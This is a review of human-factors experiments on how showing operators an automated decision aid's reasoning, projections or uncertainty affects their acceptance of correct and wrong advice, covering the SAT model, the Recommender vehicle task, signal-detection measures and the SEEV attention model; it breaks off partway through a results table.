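# Why showing people an automated system's reasoning changes their decisions: candidate mechanisms and how to test them

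## What transparency means and what it was expected to do

A decision aid is a computer system that recommends an option to a person, called the operator, who makes the final choice. Organisations in defence, finance, healthcare and aviation use such aids, which are sometimes wrong. In research on how people work with these aids, transparency means information shown to the operator about the system's goals, reasoning, predicted outcomes or uncertainty. For more than a decade, human-factors researchers, who study how people and machines perform together, have run experiments that vary how much of this information appears on the screen and measure the effect on people's decisions. The decisions often change, but the reasons are far less settled.

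### One mission

Many of these experiments use a simulated task where the operator chooses which of two uninhabited vehicles to send on a mission. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent version in which undergraduates trained for most of an hour and practised 20 missions before the automated aid appeared.

A map shows a search area, two vehicles (air, ground or sea-surface) and their routes. Each vehicle has a score for three capabilities: the time it needs to arrive, how easily third parties could discover it, and how much fuel it uses. Lower scores are better. Each capability has a weight that changes from mission to mission. If fuel counts for 80% and the other two for 10% each, the operator only has to find the vehicle that uses less fuel. Weights of 40%, 40% and 20% make the choice harder because no single capability determines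 it. Yellow symbols on the map mark four environmental factors, such as rain. A factor on a vehicle's route changes one of that vehicle's scores by a stated amount, and the operator can ignore factors on neither route.

The aid, called the Recommender, recommends one vehicle as Plan A. The operator has up to 30 seconds to accept Plan A or choose the other vehicle, Plan B, and then learns whether the recommendation and the final choice were correct. The Recommender is right on 80% of missions. On the rest, it leaves out a relevant factor, miscalculates a factor's impact, or does both. The experimenters told participants that it was highly reliable but not perfect.

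In a made-up example, fuel carries 80% of the weight in choosing between two vehicles, and lower scores are better. Vehicle 1 starts with a fuel score of 40 and vehicle 2 with 45, so vehicle 1 looks better. But rain on vehicle 1's route raises its score by 10 to 50, which makes vehicle 2 the right choice. If the aid doesn't account for the rain, it recommends vehicle 1.

The low-transparency display shows the operator the recommendation and a table of the three capabilities, with larger rows for those the aid weights more heavily. The operator has to work out the rest of the reasoning from the map. The high-transparency display also marks in the table which vehicle the aid rates as better and which as poorer on each capability, and it adds a bar graph of the aid's calculated scores next to the table. The graph shows, above each bar, the symbols of the factors the aid used and the amount it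 added or subtracted for each. A green border surrounds the bar of the vehicle the aid rates as better.

In the rain example, the bar for vehicle 1's fuel would read 40 with no rain symbol above it, and the green border would be around the wrong bar. The screen doesn't mark the mistake. An operator finds it by noticing that the map has a rain symbol and the graph doesn't. A hurried operator could just as easily glance at the green borders, see that they agree with Plan A, and accept it. So the same display gives operators a way to check the advice and a plausible-looking reason to follow it.

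An error is also not always a reason to reject the advice. On a tenth of the missions where the advice is correct, the Recommender makes a mistake too small to change its recommendation. The researchers included these missions so that participants would not choose Plan B as soon as they saw a mistake.

### Aids, agents and the problem they created

The Recommender is simple by the standards of this literature. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, distinguishes automation from autonomous systems. Automation follows programmed rules to reach a pre-defined outcome, as a programmable thermostat does. An autonomous system can learn from its environment and direct its own behaviour to some degree, which makes it harder to predict. An agent is hardware or software that runs for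 long periods without human intervention, communicates with people or other agents, senses and reacts to its surroundings, and acts in anticipation of what comes next. Agents range from very simple to fully autonomous.

Under these definitions, the Recommender is automation. Some of the other experiments simulate agents, such as a robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad. The distinction has limited importance for participants, because in three of the five early studies that Bhaskara reviewed, they chose between the recommended plan and the other one, as in the vehicle task.

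The military became interested in transparency because it wanted one operator to supervise several vehicles. This strains the operator's attention, and according to Bhaskara, operators are likely to lose track of the situation, rely too heavily on the system, or let their own skills decay. They also often struggle to understand why a complex system made a decision, and so come to doubt the system even when it is right.

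People can rely on automation too much or too little, and both failures had happened outside the laboratory. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. They also describe paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Researchers call the first pattern misuse and the second disuse. With a decision aid, misuse is accepting wrong advice and disuse is rejecting correct advice. A remedy for one can easily worsen the other. For example, a warning that the aid makes mistakes may reduce misuse but increase disuse. Researchers hoped that transparency would reduce both.

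### A property of the display or a state of mind?

Definitions of transparency differ on whether it is a state of the operator or a property of the interface, and the difference is important. Bhaskara describes it as the operator's awareness of what an agent is doing and intends to do. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory report, defines it as "the descriptive quality of an interface", meaning how well the interface lets an operator comprehend an agent's intent, performance, plans and reasoning.

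If transparency means the operator's awareness, then it improves the operator's understanding by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. The claim can be false if transparency means information on a screen, because people may not look at the information or may misread it. This second definition fits the experiments, since they all manipulate what is on the screen.

The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) distinguishes display transparency, a real-time view of what the system is doing, from explainability, an account after the fact of the logic or factors behind an action or recommendation. The committee thinks people in fast-moving military work will base their decisions mostly on the real-time display, while explanations will mainly improve their mental models (their understanding of how the system works and when it fails) for later use. The vehicle task has features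 of both, because its bar graph is on the screen during the decision but shows how the aid reached its answer.

### The SAT model

Chen and colleagues' report introduced the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, the framework that most often guides the design of these displays. The model sorts the information they show into three levels.

Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it took into account. Level 3 covers the consequences it predicts, the chance of success or failure, and the uncertainty around those projections. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a later restatement of the model, describes all three levels for the supply-carrying robot. The robot's Level 1 display included its location, resources and current goal.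 Level 2 added the main motive behind its present action, such as saving time. Level 3 added its expected resource use and arrival time.

The three-part structure comes from Mica Endsley's 1995 theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the relevant elements of a situation, comprehends what they mean together, and projects what will happen next. For example, a pilot sees three enemy aircraft, infers their probable purpose from their positions, and judges how likely they are to attack. The SAT model applies this structure to an agent. Level 1 information should help the operator perceive what the agent is doing, Level 2 comprehend it, and Level 3 project its future.

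A second source is work on trust. Lee and See identified three bases of people's trust in automation: purpose (whether people are using the system as its designer intended), process (whether its algorithms suit the task), and performance (how reliably and predictably it operates). Chen and colleagues give the example of an unmanned vehicle that its operator knows to be unreliable on certain terrain but good at marking threats with a laser pointer.

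The third source, the beliefs-desires-intentions framework, comes from computer science and describes how a rational agent works. The agent has information about the world (beliefs), goals it could pursue (desires), and goals it has committed to (intentions). It updates its beliefs from what it senses and is told, selects a goal, and carries out a plan. The framework implies that a display should show the operator what the agent believes as well as what it is trying to do.

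In Endsley's theory each level of awareness builds on the one before, but Chen and colleagues don't require this of the levels in the SAT model. They suggest that under time pressure an operator may need only the proposed action and the projected outcome, without the reasoning in between. Bhaskara pointed out in 2017 that nobody had tested this.

Experimenters have also varied in what they include at each level. Uncertainty belongs to Level 3 in the original model, but several studies add it as a separate step above the three levels. Tatasciore and colleagues equate their low-transparency display roughly with Level 1 and their high-transparency display with all three levels together. If people decide differently with the high-transparency display, researchers cannot tell from this comparison whether the reasoning, the projections or the green borders made the difference.

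### Lyons's wider list

A year before the SAT model, Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, had set out a broader scheme, meant for robots. One half, robot-to-human transparency, is what the robot should convey about itself and the world. It has four parts:

- The intentional model covers what the robot is for and how it will behave towards people, including whether it might ever override a human order.
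- The task model covers its current goals, progress, capabilities and errors. An operator who knows that a rescue robot is checking a victim for signs of life will not worry that it has hovered in one place for minutes.
- The analytical model covers how it reaches decisions. If the robot combines satellite images with ground sensors, and the operator learns that someone has compromised the sensors, the operator knows to take more manual control.
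- The environment model covers what the robot registers of terrain, weather, hostility and time limits.

The other half is robot-of-human transparency, in which the robot conveys the information it has about the person. It includes a teamwork model (who is responsible for which task, and how much autonomy the robot currently has) and a human state model (whether the person is overloaded, distressed or tired). The 2018 restatement of the SAT model similarly added two-way transparency between human and agent. But nearly all the experiments discussed here concern information flowing from machine to person.

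Lyons also saw training, alongside the interface, as a way to provide transparency. He argued that a deep understanding of a robot could change how people rely on it, and so urged caution about studies that give novices only a short session with a system. The same caution applies to studies in which undergraduates use the Recommender for a single afternoon.

### Scoring the decisions

The operator can accept or reject the aid's advice, and the aid can be right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes. Chen and colleagues named them using terms from signal detection theory, which separates how well people detect a signal from how readily they report one. Here, the "signal" is that the aid is correct.

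| | Aid is right | Aid is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operator accepts | Hit | False alarm (misuse) |
| Operator rejects | Miss (disuse) | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of correct recommendations that the operator accepts. The false alarm rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the operator accepts, and the correct rejection rate is the share of wrong ones that the operator rejects. When there are only two vehicles to choose from, rejecting a wrong recommendation leaves the right answer. When there are more, an operator can correctly reject a recommendation and still choose the wrong option, which Chen and colleagues count as a separate kind of error.

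Neither rate means much without the other. An operator who accepts Plan A every time has a perfect hit rate, a correct rejection rate of zero, and, since the Recommender is 80% reliable, the right vehicle on 80% of missions without reading anything. Two further measures pull apart what the rates mix together:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion to a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance on this scale between the rates at which the operator accepts good and bad advice. It is zero for someone who accepts both equally often. Response bias, c, is the operator's general tendency to agree or disagree, regardless of whether the advice is good. Negative values mean a tendency to agree.

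Two hypothetical operators can be equally good at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones (d′) but differ in how readily they accept recommendations (c). The first accepts 90% of the correct recommendations and 40% of the wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.5 and a c of about −0.5. The second accepts 78% of the correct ones and 22% of the wrong ones, which also gives a d′ of about 1.5, but a c of zero. With an aid that is right 80% of the time, the first operator gets 84% of missions right and the second gets 78%. Some leaning towards agreement is therefore sensible when an aid is usually right, and a negative c is not in itself a sign of complacency.

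The two rates are based on different amounts of data. A block of 50 missions with an 80% reliable aid contains 40 correct recommendations and ten wrong ones, so each decision about a wrong recommendation changes a participant's correct rejection rate by ten percentage points. For any one person, these experiments therefore measure misuse least precisely, even though it is the outcome that most worries designers.

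### The chain nobody had tested

According to Bhaskara's review, the early experiments assumed that transparency information lets the operator form an accurate mental model of the system, which leads to calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the system is. Calibrated trust would then lead to appropriate reliance, and so to better situation awareness and performance. In the vehicle task, for example, an operator would see from the bar graphs over repeated missions that the Recommender tends to overlook factors on the map. The operator would come to trust it less on missions with several relevant factors, check those missions more carefully, reject more of the bad advice, and score higher.

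Chen and colleagues had drawn a shorter version, from transparency to calibrated trust, then to the decision whether to use the automation, and then to performance. They were explicit that trust should not simply go up, because showing an operator more about an unreliable agent ought to lower trust in it. So a higher average score on a trust questionnaire, which studies often report as a benefit of transparency, does not by itself support the chain. They also expected workload to rise, because operators would have more to read, unless the display did some of their calculations for them.

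The versions disagree about where situation awareness belongs in the causal chain. In Bhaskara's account of the field's assumption, it is a final outcome, alongside performance. In the SAT model, the display supports it directly. In the National Academies committee's account, real-time displays contribute to situation awareness, while explanations contribute to mental models, which improve awareness later. These are different causal claims, and measuring only the first and last links would not distinguish between them.

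The early studies mostly measured only the first and last links. Of the five that Bhaskara reviewed, one measured situation awareness and none measured the accuracy of operators' mental models. Three measured trust by questionnaire, which shows how much trust people report but not whether they trust the right recommendations. The studies found inconsistent effects on performance, and Bhaskara concluded that the processes behind these effects still needed direct investigation.

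An effect is a difference in outcome between one display and another. A mechanism is the process in the operator that produces the difference. Suppose hit rates rise when the bar graphs appear. Operators may be comparing the graphs with the map and confirming that the advice is sound. They may be counting green borders and agreeing with whatever the borders favour. Or the detailed display may just make the system look more competent. The correct rejection rate can help distinguish these explanations, because checking should raise it, while the other two processes should leave it unchanged or lower it. d′ and c quantify that contrast.

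However, a higher d′ does not necessarily show that an operator has learned when the Recommender fails. With the bar graphs, the operator no longer has to add up fuel scores, which leaves more of the half-minute for looking at the map. The operator may therefore catch more errors without that knowledge, and can end up with the same d′ as someone who has worked out exactly when the Recommender fails and knows where to look.

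## What the experiments have found

Operators who can see an aid's reasoning usually accept more of its correct recommendations. Results are mixed on whether they also reject more of its wrong ones. Any explanation of why transparency changes decisions has to account for both findings. The second is harder to explain because the experiments differ in what they showed operators, how often the aid failed and why it failed.

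### Showing reasoning, then uncertainty

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016) reports the clearest gains among the early experiments. Participants carried out missions by giving orders to a mixed team of uninhabited vehicles. On each mission, an agent recommended a Plan A and a second choice, Plan B. Every participant completed eight missions with each of three displays.

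The first display showed only a basic plan. According to Bhaskara, the second added the factors behind the agent's preference for Plan A, such as speed and coverage, in a text box and in a wheel-shaped graphic with a wedge for each factor. The third added what the agent was unsure about, using see-through wedges and vehicle icons, along with short notes (for example, that the effect of fog on speed was uncertain).

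The agent was wrong on three of the eight missions in each block because it did not account for outside information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence. Participants received four messages before each mission, two of them relevant. The information the display gave in support of the plan was always accurate, whereas in the Recommender task the bar graph itself contains the mistake. Mercado's participants could catch a bad plan by noticing that it didn't fit a message they had read.

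Bhaskara reports a hit rate of 87% and a correct rejection rate of 67% with reasoning, and 89% and 81% with uncertainty added. For the plan-only display, the review gives only the gains from adding reasoning, which were 11 points in hits and 12 in correct rejections. The plan-only rates of 76% and 55% are derived by subtracting these gains, and the d′ and c values below are also derived.

| Display | Hit rate | Correct rejection rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
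|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% (derived) | 55% (derived) | 45% | 0.83 | −0.29 |
| Plan and reasoning | 87% | 67% | 33% | 1.57 | −0.34 |
| Plan, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 19% | 2.10 | −0.17 |

For the middle row, z(87%) is about 1.13 and z(33%) is about −0.44. d′ is their difference, 1.57, and c is half their sum (0.69) with the sign reversed, or about −0.34.

Adding the reasoning nearly doubled d′, meaning participants became much better at telling good plans from bad ones. It barely changed c, which measures their general readiness to agree. Adding information about uncertainty raised d′ again and moved c towards zero, so participants also became less inclined to agree. Greater scepticism alone can't explain the effect of adding uncertainty. If d′ had stayed at 1.57, a rise in correct rejections to 81% would have lowered the hit rate to about 75%, but the hit rate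 rose slightly, to 89%.

Plan A was correct on five missions out of eight, so someone who always accepted it would get 62.5% right. Mercado's participants got about 68% right when they saw only the plan, 80% when they also saw the system's reasoning, and 86% when they saw its uncertainty as well.

The d′ and c values are approximate because they come from group averages. The function z is curved, so a d′ calculated from average rates differs from the average of the participants' own d′ values. Individual values would have problems too, because each participant saw only three wrong recommendations per display, and a personal correct rejection rate could therefore only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Researchers have to adjust rates of 0% and 100% because they have no finite z. Tatasciore and colleagues replace a perfect score on n trials with (n − 0.5)/n, which turns 100% into 83% when there are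 three trials. A participant's d′ would then depend heavily on the adjustment. The order of the three displays is more reliable than the exact distances between them.

Mercado and colleagues found that these gains came with no difference in decision time between displays and no increase in workload with transparency, on either ratings or objective measures. They contrasted this with earlier work, in which transparency had improved performance but also increased workload and response time. Participants also reported more trust in the agent's recommendations with the fullest display than with the plan alone.

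### When more information undid the gain

Wright and colleagues (2016) found that showing people an agent's reasoning had a benefit, but that the benefit disappeared when the display also showed the age of the information behind it. Participants guided a convoy through a simulated city while answering messages from command and watching for threats. The agent, RoboLeader, suggested six route changes in each scenario, and four of the six were right. One display showed only the recommendation. Another added the reason, such as dense fog in the area. A third also gave the age of the report behind that reason, such as one hour.

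Bhaskara reports that participants who saw the reason accepted significantly fewer wrong recommendations than participants with either of the other displays. When the display also showed the age of the report, participants no longer accepted significantly fewer wrong recommendations than those who saw only the recommendation. The rate at which participants rejected correct recommendations did not differ between the three displays. When Wright and colleagues combined correct acceptances and correct rejections into one score, the advantage of showing the reason was only marginal.

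Bhaskara suggests that too much information had made operators complacent, but the third display added only one short line. Wright and colleagues noted that this line seemed to create ambiguity because it did not tell participants how confident RoboLeader was. Someone who reads that a fog report is an hour old has to guess whether the fog has cleared. This ambiguity, rather than the amount of text, may have caused the harm. The experiment could not separate the two because it had no condition with an equally long but unambiguous line.

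In a second experiment, Wright and colleagues gave participants more information of their own about the surroundings. Participants then rejected more recommendations regardless of which display they saw, and seeing the agent's reasoning had little effect on complacency. In the first experiment, "dense fog" may have both explained the recommendation and given participants information about the road ahead. If so, the explanation would have added less once participants could learn about the road from other sources.

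Participants' trust and usability ratings did not match how well they avoided bad advice. In the first experiment, average trust did not differ overall between the displays, but it followed a slight curve. Trust was lowest when participants saw the reason without the age of the report, which was also when they made the fewest wrong acceptances, and highest when they saw both. They also rated the reason-only display less usable than either of the others. If Wright and colleagues had judged the displays by trust and usability alone, the one with the fewest wrong acceptances would have ranked last.

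An earlier route-planning study from Wright's group shows a similar reversal. Participants chose among three routes for a team of soldiers, and in the second of two experiments a robot went with them. Participants used less fuel when the screen gave reasons for each route than when it showed only basic information. When the researchers added a graph of how each route would affect resources over the whole mission, fuel use rose again, but not to the level seen with basic information alone. The evidence for this reversal is weaker because it comes from only one of several outcomes, and battery use did not differ between the displays. Participants also spent longer at each checkpoint with either of the fuller displays, which makes this one of the few experiments where transparency slowed people down.

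*Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2017) separated the effect of showing projected outcomes from the effect of showing uncertainty. All participants saw some of the agent's reasoning. One display showed only that, a second added the projected success of each plan, and a third also listed the information the agent lacked and what it assumed instead. In one example, the length of a search for a man was uncertain, and the agent assumed he would be found quickly.

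Stowers and colleagues found that hit rates were highest with the uncertainty statement and lowest with reasoning alone. Usability scores were highest with the projections and lowest once the uncertainty statement appeared. Bhaskara pointed out that the paper gives no statistics for these comparisons, so the differences may be due to chance. The paper also gives no correct rejection rates, so a higher hit rate could mean better judgement or just more agreement with the system. Stowers and colleagues concluded that transparency helps performance, usability and trust, but that showing uncertainty may harm usability and trust. A later article, *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (2020), examined response time, workload and trust calibration in a simulated base-defence task.

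The early evidence on showing uncertainty is mixed. Displaying it was associated with better decisions and higher trust in Mercado's experiment, but with lower usability scores in Stowers's. In an experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues, projected outcomes improved situation awareness, but the improvement was no longer reliable once the display also showed uncertainty. Part of the conflict may arise because Mercado's fullest display added uncertainty directly to the reasoning, while the other two teams added it to a screen that already showed projections.

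### The Recommender experiments

Researchers at the University of Western Australia and their collaborators have since gathered more evidence with the Recommender. Their results are more consistent than those of the early studies and less favorable to transparency than Mercado's.

Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, compared a more and a less detailed display with aids of higher and lower reliability. Participants accepted an average of 94% of correct recommendations (the hit rate) with the more detailed display and 88% with the less detailed one, so the added detail reduced disuse of the aid. It made no reliable difference to how often they rejected incorrect recommendations, so misuse stayed about the same. With the less detailed display, participants accepted fewer correct recommendations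 from the less reliable aid, but the aid's reliability made no significant difference to the hit rate with the more detailed display.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports the same combination of more hits, an unchanged correct rejection rate, a higher d′ and a stronger tendency to agree with the aid. The researchers also varied whether the aid displayed its confidence in each recommendation. This had no overall effect on hits, correct rejections or d′, but it changed when people relied on the aid. On missions with low confidence, participants rejected more of both the wrong and the correct advice, and they took longer to decide.

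That looks like a general drop in reliance on the aid, whereas in Mercado's experiment, operators with the uncertainty information rejected wrong advice more often with no loss of hits. This is possibly because Mercado's display named what was uncertain, such as the effect of fog on speed, which gave operators something specific to check, while a confidence rating only warns that the advice may be wrong. No experiment has yet compared the two kinds of information in the same task.

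The formulas link the higher d′ to the stronger tendency to agree, so these are not two separate findings. If the hit rate rises and the correct rejection rate stays the same, d′ rises by the change in z(hit rate) and c falls by half that change. Suppose that operators correctly reject 70% of wrong recommendations with both displays, and that their hit rate rises from 88% to 94%. Then d′ rises from 1.70 to 2.08 and c falls from −0.33 to −0.52.

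If operators had only become more willing to agree, with d′ fixed at 1.70, a hit rate of 94% would have brought their correct rejection rate down to about 56%, but it stayed steady. Two explanations fit this result. Operators may have become both better at telling good advice from bad and more willing to agree, with the two effects cancelling out on wrong advice. Or the display may have helped them confirm correct advice but not reject wrong advice. d′ and c can't be used to distinguish these explanations, because both are calculated from the same two rates.

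Tatasciore and colleagues pooled six experiments that used the same or a very similar vehicle task. Four were earlier studies, and two were new experiments that also let participants choose how much detail to see in some blocks. For each experiment, they calculated the difference between the high-transparency and low-transparency displays, and they gave more weight to more precise estimates. They used a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to vary between experiments.

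Across the pooled experiments, the high-transparency display raised hit rates, d′, and ratings of trust and usability, sped up correct decisions, and lowered workload ratings. It also strengthened participants' tendency to agree with the aid. It did not reliably increase correct rejections, and Tatasciore and colleagues attribute the improvement in d′ to the hits. The analysis of decision times excludes one experiment that manipulated how long participants had to decide. The analyses of workload, trust and usability exclude another, in which the two displays alternated within a block and participants rated them together.

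Neither of the two new experiments found a significant overall difference in d′. In the first, with 73 participants, the hit rate rose from 88% to 92% with the high-transparency display, but c moved from −0.30 to −0.48 and the correct rejection rate was slightly but not significantly lower. Participants had six seconds to study each mission before the advice appeared, and the two displays came in random order. The researchers thought either feature might have weakened the benefit. The second experiment, with 88 participants, removed both features, and the overall difference in d′ still fell just short of significance (p = 0.07).

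Practice seems to matter in that second experiment. Among participants in their first block of 50 missions, the high-transparency display made no difference to d′. Among those in their third and last block, it produced a higher d′ and faster correct decisions than the low-transparency display. For both measures, the difference between displays depended significantly on the order of the blocks. But the comparisons within each block are between different people, with only 58 in the last block, so they need repeating. If the benefit does appear only after practice, that would be some evidence against the idea that a detailed display works by making the aid look competent, since that impression should form at first sight. It would fit better with people learning to read the bar graphs.

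Pooling the new experiments with the older ones gives a fairer estimate than using the published successes alone, and Tatasciore and colleagues argue that such analyses should include every result. But all six experiments come from one research group and use one family of tasks. The two new ones tested undergraduates who were still improving at the task when they finished. Each participant also saw few wrong recommendations, so a small gain or loss in correct rejections remains possible.

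Two differences between the tasks could explain why Mercado's participants rejected much more bad advice and the Recommender's users did not. The first is the source of the error. Mercado's display was accurate but omitted the commander's latest message, so the operator could still notice the conflict. The Recommender's display could put green borders around the wrong vehicle, which gave the operator another reason to accept the advice. The second is how often the advice was wrong. Mercado's agent was wrong on 37.5% of missions, compared with 20% for the Recommender, so its users had more reason to expect errors. Because the tasks also differ in the information on the screen, comparing the published results cannot show which difference is responsible.

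### Other tasks and wider reviews

Reviews that cover more kinds of work also tend to find benefits. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review by van de Merwe and colleagues, found studies in which transparency led operators to accept more correct proposals and reject more wrong ones. In other studies, operators responded faster to system faults, started evasive manoeuvres for uninhabited aircraft sooner, or needed less time to judge plans for a joint helicopter and drone mission.

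The review's measures of performance include accuracy, response time, self-rated performance, how much operators checked the advice, whether they explored alternatives and how often they agreed with proposals. These measures can conflict. An operator who checks more carefully may take longer, and one who agrees more often does better only if the advice is good. A count of favourable results across such measures can show that transparency changes behaviour in many settings, but it is weak evidence about whether transparency reduces misuse in any one of them.

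A meta-analysis by Rajabiyazdi, however, could not conclude that transparency helps on average. That is compatible with the pooled Recommender results. Tatasciore and colleagues included only their own group's experiments with the vehicle task, which compared nearly the same pair of displays, so a modest effect had a good chance of being detected. A wider analysis has to average over displays that are described as equally transparent but have little else in common. In the five early studies that Bhaskara reviewed, for example, the "high" level of transparency meant showing projected outcomes in three, uncertainty in one and the age of a report in another. Failing to find an average benefit across such different displays doesn't show that none of them works.

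Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, conducted three studies in conditions closer to real work, using a full-scope simulator that reproduces a nuclear plant's control room. They tested a long-standing design principle that operators should be able to see the automation's responsibilities, capabilities, goals and activities directly.

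The results depended on which layer of automation the display showed. Component-level displays show what the automatic controls of individual pieces of equipment are doing, while agent-level displays show what a system that carries out larger parts of the job is doing. Component-level displays shortened response times, but agent-level displays did not bring the same benefit. Operators may find it easier to use information about a single device than to follow an agent through a series of steps. The two kinds of display also differ in how much the operator must already know about the plant to spot a mistake. These studies had no Plan A and Plan B, so their results can't be converted into hit rates and correct rejection rates, but they are a reason not to assume that a benefit from one kind of display will carry over to another.

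### The findings to explain

A proposed mechanism has to account for these results, some of them much firmer than others:

1. Operators accept more correct advice when they see the aid's reasoning. This is the most consistent effect, although Wright and colleagues did not find it.
2. Correct rejections show no reliable gain in the Recommender experiments, but they rose sharply in Mercado's experiment, and Wright's participants accepted less bad advice when they saw the reason for it.
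3. Operators usually decide as fast or faster with more to read, and they rate their workload as no higher or even lower.
4. Extra information beyond the reasoning sometimes helps and sometimes cancels the benefit, even when it amounts to a single line.
5. Reported trust and usability can rise or fall independently of how well operators separate good advice from bad.
6. The benefit may appear only after practice, on the evidence of one experiment.

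## Attention: whether operators look at and use the information

An operator who never looks at the bar graph decides as if it weren't there. One explanation for the mixed results starts from this point. It holds that extra information can correct a wrong recommendation only if four things happen in order:

1. The display shows how the aid reached its advice.
2. The operator expects the information to be worth the effort of reading, and looks at it.
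3. The operator compares it with the raw task information. Researchers call this verification.
4. If the two disagree, the operator works out whether the mistake changes the answer, and rejects the advice if it does.

In the rain example, an operator who stops after reading the graph still sees a good case for Plan A.

When Plan A is right, an operator who glances at the green borders, stops reading and accepts the advice still decides correctly. Shallow reading could therefore raise the hit rate without raising the correct rejection rate, which is the pattern in the pooled Recommender experiments. Overtrust in the aid would produce the same pattern, so these results can't confirm that attention is the cause.

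Tatasciore and colleagues draw on theories in which people seek out information, and process it thoroughly, when they expect it to be valuable. The expected value of a check is the chance that it improves the decision multiplied by the value of the improvement. For an operator who would otherwise accept every recommendation, checking can help on at most one mission in five if the aid is right on 80% of missions, and at most one in twenty if it is right on 95%. Nothing marks the bad recommendations in advance, so the operator has to check on every mission to catch them. Skipping the check can therefore be reasonable, especially when the aid is very reliable.

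By this reasoning, people should check more when mistakes have worse consequences, when checking takes less work, and when they have no recommendation to rely on. There is experimental evidence on each prediction, but only some of it fits.

### A formula for where people look

The SEEV model, which the psychologist Christopher Wickens and colleagues have developed since 2001, predicts how likely a person is to look at a particular area of a display or scene. Its name stands for salience, effort, expectancy and value. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, built it into software that simulates pilots and their cockpits. They give the formula as:

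P(AOI) = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V

AOI means "area of interest". The capital letters stand for properties of the display or the surroundings, and the lowercase letters are weights for how strongly each property guides the person's attention.

- Salience (S) is how much an event catches the eye. Gore and colleagues rate it from 1, for a change with no increase in brightness, to 4, for repeated flashing.
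- Effort (EF) is the work of moving attention to the area. The software divides the angle between the current point of gaze and the new area by 90 degrees, with a maximum of 1.
- Expectancy (EX) is how often the information in the area changes. The user of the software sets it to none, low, moderate or high, which become 0, 0.333, 0.666 and 1.
- Value (V) is how much the area matters to the person's tasks. The software multiplies the importance of each task by the area's relevance to it, and adds up the results.

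In their cockpit example, avoiding a collision has an importance of 0.8, and holding speed and heading has an importance of 0.2. The front window has a relevance of 0.6 to the first task and 0.1 to the second, so its value is (0.8 × 0.6) + (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.5. The main flight display is irrelevant to avoiding a collision and has a relevance of 0.4 to holding speed and heading, so its value is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08.

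The same calculation works for a transparency panel. Suppose an operator in the vehicle task wants to finish each mission quickly and to catch the aid's mistakes. The numbers are made up. The recommendation has a relevance of 0.6 to finishing quickly and zero to catching mistakes. The map and the bar graph each have a relevance of 0.2 to finishing quickly and 0.5 to catching mistakes.

| Importance of each task | Value of the recommendation | Value of the map | Value of the bar graph |
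|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing quickly 0.8, catching mistakes 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Finishing quickly 0.5, catching mistakes 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Layout can matter more than these priorities. With every weight set to 1, moving the graph from 9 to 27 degrees away from the recommendation raises its effort from 0.1 to 0.3, which lowers its score by 0.2. The change in priorities in the table raises the score by only 0.09.

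SEEV predicts where operators look, but catching an error takes more than looking. An operator could look at the graph often and never compare it with the map. Effort in this version covers only the distance to the area, although checking a recommendation also takes memory and arithmetic. SEEV also adds expectancy to value, whereas an expected value multiplies a probability by a payoff, so SEEV predicts that a graph that changes on every mission will attract looks even if it never affects a decision.

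Operators may also miss mistakes that aren't salient. When the Recommender overlooks the rain, nothing flashes or changes colour where the rain symbol should be. Failures to notice unexpected events that don't stand out have contributed to many aircraft accidents, and Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) extended SEEV to predict when pilots would miss such events. The Recommender's mistakes are much more common than cockpit emergencies, but many are just as inconspicuous.

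Eye-tracking gives some support to the idea that people look more when a system shows them more. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Box to Transparency*, tracked the gaze of 29 people in a simulated self-driving car. Participants explored the scene least when the car showed nothing about its state. But the length of their fixations did not differ significantly between a standard display and one that also explained the car's intentions and reasoning. These participants were supervising the car and had no recommendation to accept or reject. Fixations also don't show how someone used the information. In the Recommender experiments, researchers have had to infer attention from choices, decision times and what participants report.

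### Information with and without a recommendation

A recommendation may discourage people from reading the information that comes with it, because they already have an answer. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* by separating the information from the recommendation. As far as they knew, every earlier transparency experiment had presented the two together.

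In the vehicle task, 142 students each completed 120 missions, 60 with recommendations and 60 without. Each student used one of three displays throughout. The plainest gave only the raw task information. The medium display also used larger rows for the more heavily weighted capabilities and added bars showing the system's final score for each vehicle on each capability. The high display also showed which environmental factors the system had used and how much it had added or subtracted for each. The bars contained mistakes on some missions, both with and without recommendations.

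After choosing a vehicle, participants who had the bars got three seconds to say whether the system's information was accurate. Gegoff and colleagues used these answers as a sign of how closely people had examined the bars.

| | With recommendations | Without recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Right vehicle, all participants | 89% | 85% |
| Right vehicle, participants with extra information | 91% | 86% |
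| Right answer on whether the information was accurate | 93% | 94% |
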